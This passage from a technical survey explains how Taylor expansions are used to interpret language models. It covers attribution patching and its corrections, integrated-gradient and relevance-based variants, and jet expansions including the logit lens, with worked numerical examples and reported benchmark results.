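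A poor fit does not always matter to the model's predictions. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one block at a time with its best linear map and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's text predictions get worse. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%. Conversely, Whipp reports that the linear map for the first block of llama-160m explained 96% of the variance but raised perplexity by 76 points when used in the model.

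Results for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, show that replacing a block with a polynomial is different from describing the original block with one. For the two blocks that Whipp tested, linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, and adding 16 products barely helped. Yet Pearce and colleagues converted the same model to bilinear layers, with thousands of products each, by gradually making its activation linear during further training on 400 million tokens. The final loss was only about 0.05 higher than after the same training without the conversion. The converted model is easier to analyze, but its coefficients do not explain the original model, because the training could change what the layers computed.

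More recent work extends polynomials to other parts of language models. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) fits quadratic features to a model's activations, so that one feature can represent a curved set of activations instead of a single direction. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) includes a two-layer language model in which attention is also bilinear. Both are early steps, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

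## Expansions in hidden activations: attribution patching and jets

A Taylor expansion can use a model's internal activations as its variables instead of pixels or words. Its terms then estimate how much each component contributes to a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In a transformer, the components are usually the attention heads, which move information between words, and the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. After the last layer, a decoder turns this sum into scores for the next word.

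### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, by running the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, replacing a single activation in one run with its value from the other, and recording how the output changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses an unfinished sentence about John and Mary going to a store. In the clean prompt, John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". The output is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If inserting one head's clean activation into the corrupted run moves this difference towards "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect computations that both prompts share, such as recognizing that a name should come next. The result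 also depends on how one measures the output, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) examine closely in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

Each patch needs its own forward pass, so patching many small components takes a lot of computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

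Attribution patching, Nanda's proposal, estimates all these effects together. Let M be the output measure, a the activation in the run to be patched and a + δ its value in the other run. The estimate is the first-order Taylor term:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes to record the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass for the gradients. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times as fast as activation patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The formula is the same as gradient × input, except that the variables are internal activations and the baseline comes from the other run.

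As a small example, let M = 2a₁ + a₁a₂², the function from the earlier sections, where a₁ and a₂ are now the outputs of two heads in the same layer. The activations (a₁, a₂) are (1, 2) in the clean run and (0, 0) in the corrupted run.

| Patch | True effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, a₁ from 1 to 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Clean run, a₂ from 2 to 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Corrupted run, a₁ from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
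| Corrupted run, a₂ from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for a₁ is exact because M is linear in a₁. The error for a₂ comes only from the curvature of M in a₂, since a₁ stays fixed. The true effects also depend on which run one patches. Nanda inserts clean activations into the corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while Kramár and colleagues insert corrupted activations into the clean run. In the table, the second head matters only in the clean run. There, even exact patching counts the joint effect twice, as occlusion does.

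### Flat regions, cancellation and large activations

A first-order estimate fails badly if the gradient is nearly zero at the expansion point but larger elsewhere. In the softmax of 6 and 0 from the section on root points, lowering the 6 to 0 reduces the first attention weight by 0.498, but the first-order estimate of the reduction is only 0.015. A query or key, the vectors whose products enter the softmax, can therefore seem unimportant because the head attends almost entirely to one word. Raising the first input from 0 back to 6 gives an estimated increase of 1.5, although the weight cannot exceed 1. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, most of them where patching changed the attention weights a lot.

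When effects partly cancel, a small approximation error can also become large relative to the total. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear approximation overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for the residual stream. A patch to the residual stream is large because it replaces the sum of many contributions, and it passes through a strong nonlinearity because every later layer normalizes this sum before using it.

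*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which the paper infers that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. This does not follow if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit. In that case, the correlation (√0.27 ≈ 0.52) is almost the same as the slope, so the estimates and the true effects have about the same spread. The slope is then low because the points are scattered around the line, rather than because the estimates are generally too large.

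### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax and blocking gradients

Kramár and colleagues fix the first two failures with a variant called AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the softmax with the patched value and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, this gives the true change in the weight, −0.498. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

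To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect of −0.99 leaves an estimate of 1, so the average is no longer close to zero. Of the three neurons that this method recovered most clearly, two had direct effects of about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects. The method helps less for averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

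Researchers use attribution patching estimates as a filter and check the highest-ranked components with true patching. Checking a component that wrongly ranks high takes one extra forward pass, but one that wrongly ranks low may never be checked. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less total computation than the alternatives tested, such as patching random groups of components.

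### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a line, also helps in flat regions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies it to the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Its method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at five points between the embeddings of the two prompts and multiplies the average by the difference in activation. EAP-IG can also use the divergence of the patched model's predictions from the original ones as its output measure. Attribution patching gives no information with this measure, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero for every component.

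Hanna and colleagues used the scores to select circuits, small subnetworks meant to perform a task without the rest of the model. They tested each circuit by giving all connections outside it their corrupted activations. On subject-verb agreement, circuits selected by first-order scores failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG circuits did much better. On the name task, circuits from both methods recovered about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits selected by true patching recovered over 80%.

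EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on all six tasks, always higher than that of first-order scores. But their total error was not consistently smaller, and they ranked the full set of connections less accurately than first-order scores did. EAP-IG was better mainly at identifying the top 50 or so connections. Error remains partly because blending the prompts changes all the activations together, whereas a patch changes only one. Using more points therefore does not make the scores approach the effects of single patches.

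One can instead blend each layer's activations separately, which is closer to a patch but requires a new path for every layer. But in the benchmark *MIB* (2025), blending the inputs gave equal or better circuit scores in ten of eleven comparisons. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still prefers EAP-IG to the single gradient because of flat regions.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the activation difference used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It holds normalization statistics constant, divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, and treats an activation function such as GELU as its input times a constant. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

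For GELU, the coefficient is the output divided by the input, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. At an input of 1, this slope is 0.841 and the derivative is 1.083. If the patch sets the input to 0, the coefficient gives the exact change of −0.841. If the patch sets it to −1, the true change is −1; the coefficient gives −1.68 and the derivative gives −2.17. The rule is not exact for every patch, but it is closer than the gradient in both of these cases.

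Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. The table gives the correlations for five of their eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
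| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

Relevance patching was better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The gain was small where attribution patching already worked well, as for most attention outputs. Agreement was weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. A high correlation also does not show that the estimates are the right size, since doubling them all would not change the correlation.

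They also used relevance patching to find circuits of sparse-autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. Both approaches are in current use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026), for example, describes EAP-IG and relevance patching as its methods for comparing circuits.

### Second-order corrections

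The most direct repair is to add the next Taylor term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect of a patch as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the patched activation. One extra backward pass gives the product Hδ. For a₂ in the small case, the second-order term is ½ · 2 · (−2)² = 4, which corrects the estimate from −8 to the true −4.

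If the series is inaccurate over the whole distance, one can divide the patch into K equal steps and use a second-order expansion for each. Zhang and Wang prove that the error bound then falls in proportion to 1/K². One can compare the corrections on the attention weight that falls by 0.498 when its input goes from 6 to 0.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
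| One second-order step | −0.059 |
| Average of five gradients, spaced as in EAP-IG | −0.349 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.488 |
| True change | −0.498 |

One second-order step hardly helps, because the curve is also nearly straight at the starting point. Five such steps work well, but so would a single gradient at the middle of each of the five steps, which gives −0.498. The placement of the points can matter as much as the order of the expansion.

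Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates much worse. They then tested the full correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

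| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step overshot and doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that go beyond the range where the series converges. Using five steps avoided this increase, but the error stayed close to that of attribution patching.

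Truncation is unlikely to explain the errors that remain. Averaging the gradient along the path from a to a + δ gives the exact effect with enough points, but on the Pythia task the error was 17.3% with 10 points and about 18.5% with 35. One possible cause is a mismatch between the patch used to measure the true effect and the patch that the gradients describe, which higher-order terms would not fix.

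Zhang and Wang also say that integrated gradients is infeasible for their largest models because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their own count, ten gradients need as many backward passes as the five second-order steps they ran on those models, so the missing comparison with integrated gradients seems to have been feasible.

A large second-order term relative to the first-order term can also indicate that the first-order estimate is unreliable. The ratio is 4/8 = 0.5 for a₂ and about 3 for the attention weight, so it correctly identifies the attention weight's estimate as bad, although one correction does not fix it. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged by this ratio gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. One head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved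 it to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) later corrected the estimates without second derivatives in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They observed that the errors for one prompt tend to have the same sign, so they patched a small representative sample of components, shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and used the rest of the budget to check the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time only for checking. The error increased in eight of nine settings when they based the shift on the components with the largest estimates instead of a representative sample.

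Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On fact recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, but on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased it by 52%. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit made from them works.

### Splitting a residual network into paths

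Attribution patching assigns each component one number, which combines the component's effects on the output along all routes. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the model's output into contributions from separate routes.

The split is exact if every block is linear. Suppose that the first block adds 0.5 times the residual stream to it and the second adds 2 times the stream. An input x becomes

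(1 + 2)(1 + 0.5)x = x + 0.5x + 2x + 1x = 4.5x.

The four terms correspond to the path that skips both blocks, the two paths that go through only one block, and the path that goes through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so L blocks give 2ᴸ paths, or about 4.3 billion for 32 blocks.

With nonlinear blocks, the second block receives the sum of the input and the first block's output, and its response to a sum is generally not the sum of its responses. Chen and colleagues use jets to separate them. The jet of order k of a function f at a centre c is its Taylor series at c, truncated after order k and treated as a function of the point at which one evaluates it. If the input to a block is a sum c₁ + c₂, one can expand the block at either part and use both expansions to predict its output for the whole sum. A weighted average of the predictions is then

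f(c₁ + c₂) = w₁ Jᵏf(c₁) + w₂ Jᵏf(c₂) + remainder, with w₁ + w₂ = 1,

where both jets are evaluated at c₁ + c₂.

For example, suppose the input is 1, the first block adds 0.5, and the second block adds the square of the stream. The final stream is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5² = 3.75. The centres for the second block are 1 and 0.5, each with weight ½.

| Term | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, skipping both blocks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
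| First block only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second block, expanded at the input | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Second block, expanded at the first block's output | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Remainder | 2.375 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

At order zero, the expansion also replaces the skip connection with a weighted average, which halves the first two terms. The method then expands the decoder with the four terms as centres, which gives four paths from input to output. For larger networks, the method repeats this procedure block by block.

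The remainder disappears at order 2 because the second block is a square. Chen and colleagues warn that in general the remainder need not shrink as the order grows, because adding terms does not bring the centres any closer to the full sum. Normalization layers are likely to cause trouble because they divide by a standard deviation. For example, the series of 1/z around z = 1, evaluated at z = 3, gives 1, −1, 3 and −5 at orders 0 to 3, while the true value is 0.33. Chen and colleagues therefore present the expansion as a way of rewriting the network, not as an approximation with guaranteed accuracy. The terms and the remainder always add up to the output, because the remainder is defined as the output minus the sum of the terms.

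A small remainder does not determine how to divide the output among the paths either. At order 2, both expansions of the second block predict its exact output of 2.25, so each term is its weight times 2.25. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 2.025 and 0.225, with the remainder still at zero. At order zero, each term depends only on its own centre and weight, but the remainder is large. As the expansion becomes more accurate, the division depends more on the chosen weights. Chen and colleagues note that the expansion is not unique and treat the order and the weight-fitting procedure as settings to choose.

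### The logit lens as the order-zero case

An older tool turns out to be the simplest jet expansion. The logit lens applies the model's decoder to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and displays the words it would predict. Let v be the decoder, h_l the stream after layer l and h_L the final stream. The Taylor series of v at h_l, evaluated at h_L, starts with

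v(h_L) ≈ v(h_l) + Dv(h_l)(h_L − h_l) + …,

where Dv is the table of first derivatives. The logit lens keeps only v(h_l), the term of order zero. The first-order term adds the contributions of the later layers, passed through a linear version of the decoder.

The order-zero version works better for some models than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B in its example, and trained a separate decoder for each layer instead. Chen and colleagues report that higher-order jets gave more meaningful results than the logit lens for the same model, without extra training. The comparison is partly unfair to the logit lens, because the higher-order terms use the final stream and so contain information from later layers.

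Chen and colleagues also expand the decoder at each block's separate contribution. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, the cosine similarity between the expansion's scores and the model's own scores, averaged over 100 sentences, was close to 1. But cosine similarity ignores the scale of the scores. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, they had also fitted the weights to reduce the remainder, so the agreement is weak evidence that the individual terms are meaningful.

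### Word tables read from the weights

Some paths are simple enough to evaluate for every possible input. A path that skips all the attention heads depends only on the current token, so one can calculate its scores for every possible next token and list the strongest pairs, or bigrams. A path through one attention head gives triples of tokens. Chen and colleagues compute these lists with order-zero jets, using only the model's weights and no text. They ignore the encoding of each token's position.

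In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP favoured adding "-ing" to the current word. In Llama-2-7B, MLPs 6 and 18 both did so. To check such roles, Chen and colleagues removed components and measured the change in the relevant scores. Removing MLP 18 from Llama-2-7B had a large effect, lowering the scores for "-ing" and "-ity" by 9.69 and 11.93. The evidence for the attention heads is much weaker. Removing a head associated with mathematical text in OLMo-7B lowered the relevant score by 0.157, but removing one associated with phrases such as "into account" lowered it by only 0.0001, which changes the odds of a word by about a hundredth of a percent.

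The tables can also show how a model changes during training. Chen and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-7B saved over 555,000 training steps. The strongest pairs were at first meaningless, such as "ICU" followed by "irling", and then became common phrases such as "at least". The ten strongest had settled by about step 200,000. The loss changed little after the first 50,000 steps, but the list of the top 1,000 pairs kept moving towards the final list. Some of this movement is inevitable, because each list is compared with the final model's. The pairs also increasingly matched word frequencies in real text, which is better evidence that the model was still learning.

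The tables gave a plausible picture of fine-tuning on code, after which Llama-2-7B favoured programming terms such as "kwargs" and "getters". The picture was debatable when Chen and colleagues compared the original model with its chat version, which Meta had trained on human feedback to be less toxic.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen benchmark score | 21.25 | 0 |
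| Probability mass of toxic word pairs | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| Toxic output, no added context | 38% | 23% |
| Toxic output, very mild context | 49% | 35% |
| Toxic output, medium context | 64% | 64% |
| Toxic output, hard context | 88% | 84% |

The mass of toxic pairs fell by only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat model retains its toxic knowledge but hides it. The outputs with medium and hard context support this, but the word pairs alone do not, because these paths bypass attention and cannot show whether the model has learned to react differently to a whole prompt. The 2% drop would also need to be compared with the change in harmless pairs, since fine-tuning may have left most of the table unchanged.

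### What "order" counts inside a network

In attribution patching, a term's order is the power to which it raises the change in one component's activation. That order can differ from the term's order in the inputs. Suppose a hidden unit computes a = x₁x₂² and the output is 2x₁ + a. The output is linear in a, so the first-order estimate for patching this unit is exact. But a has order 3 in the inputs and an interaction size of 2.

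In a jet expansion, the order k is the degree of the polynomial that replaces each nonlinear function, while the length of a path is the number of blocks it passes through. The two are independent, so an order-zero path can pass through many blocks, each evaluated in full, including its nonlinearities. Neither measures how many words interact. A path through a single attention head can combine several words, while a path through every MLP and no attention head depends on only one. These expansions therefore rank components and paths, and dividing the output among the words of the prompt would still require an expansion in the inputs.
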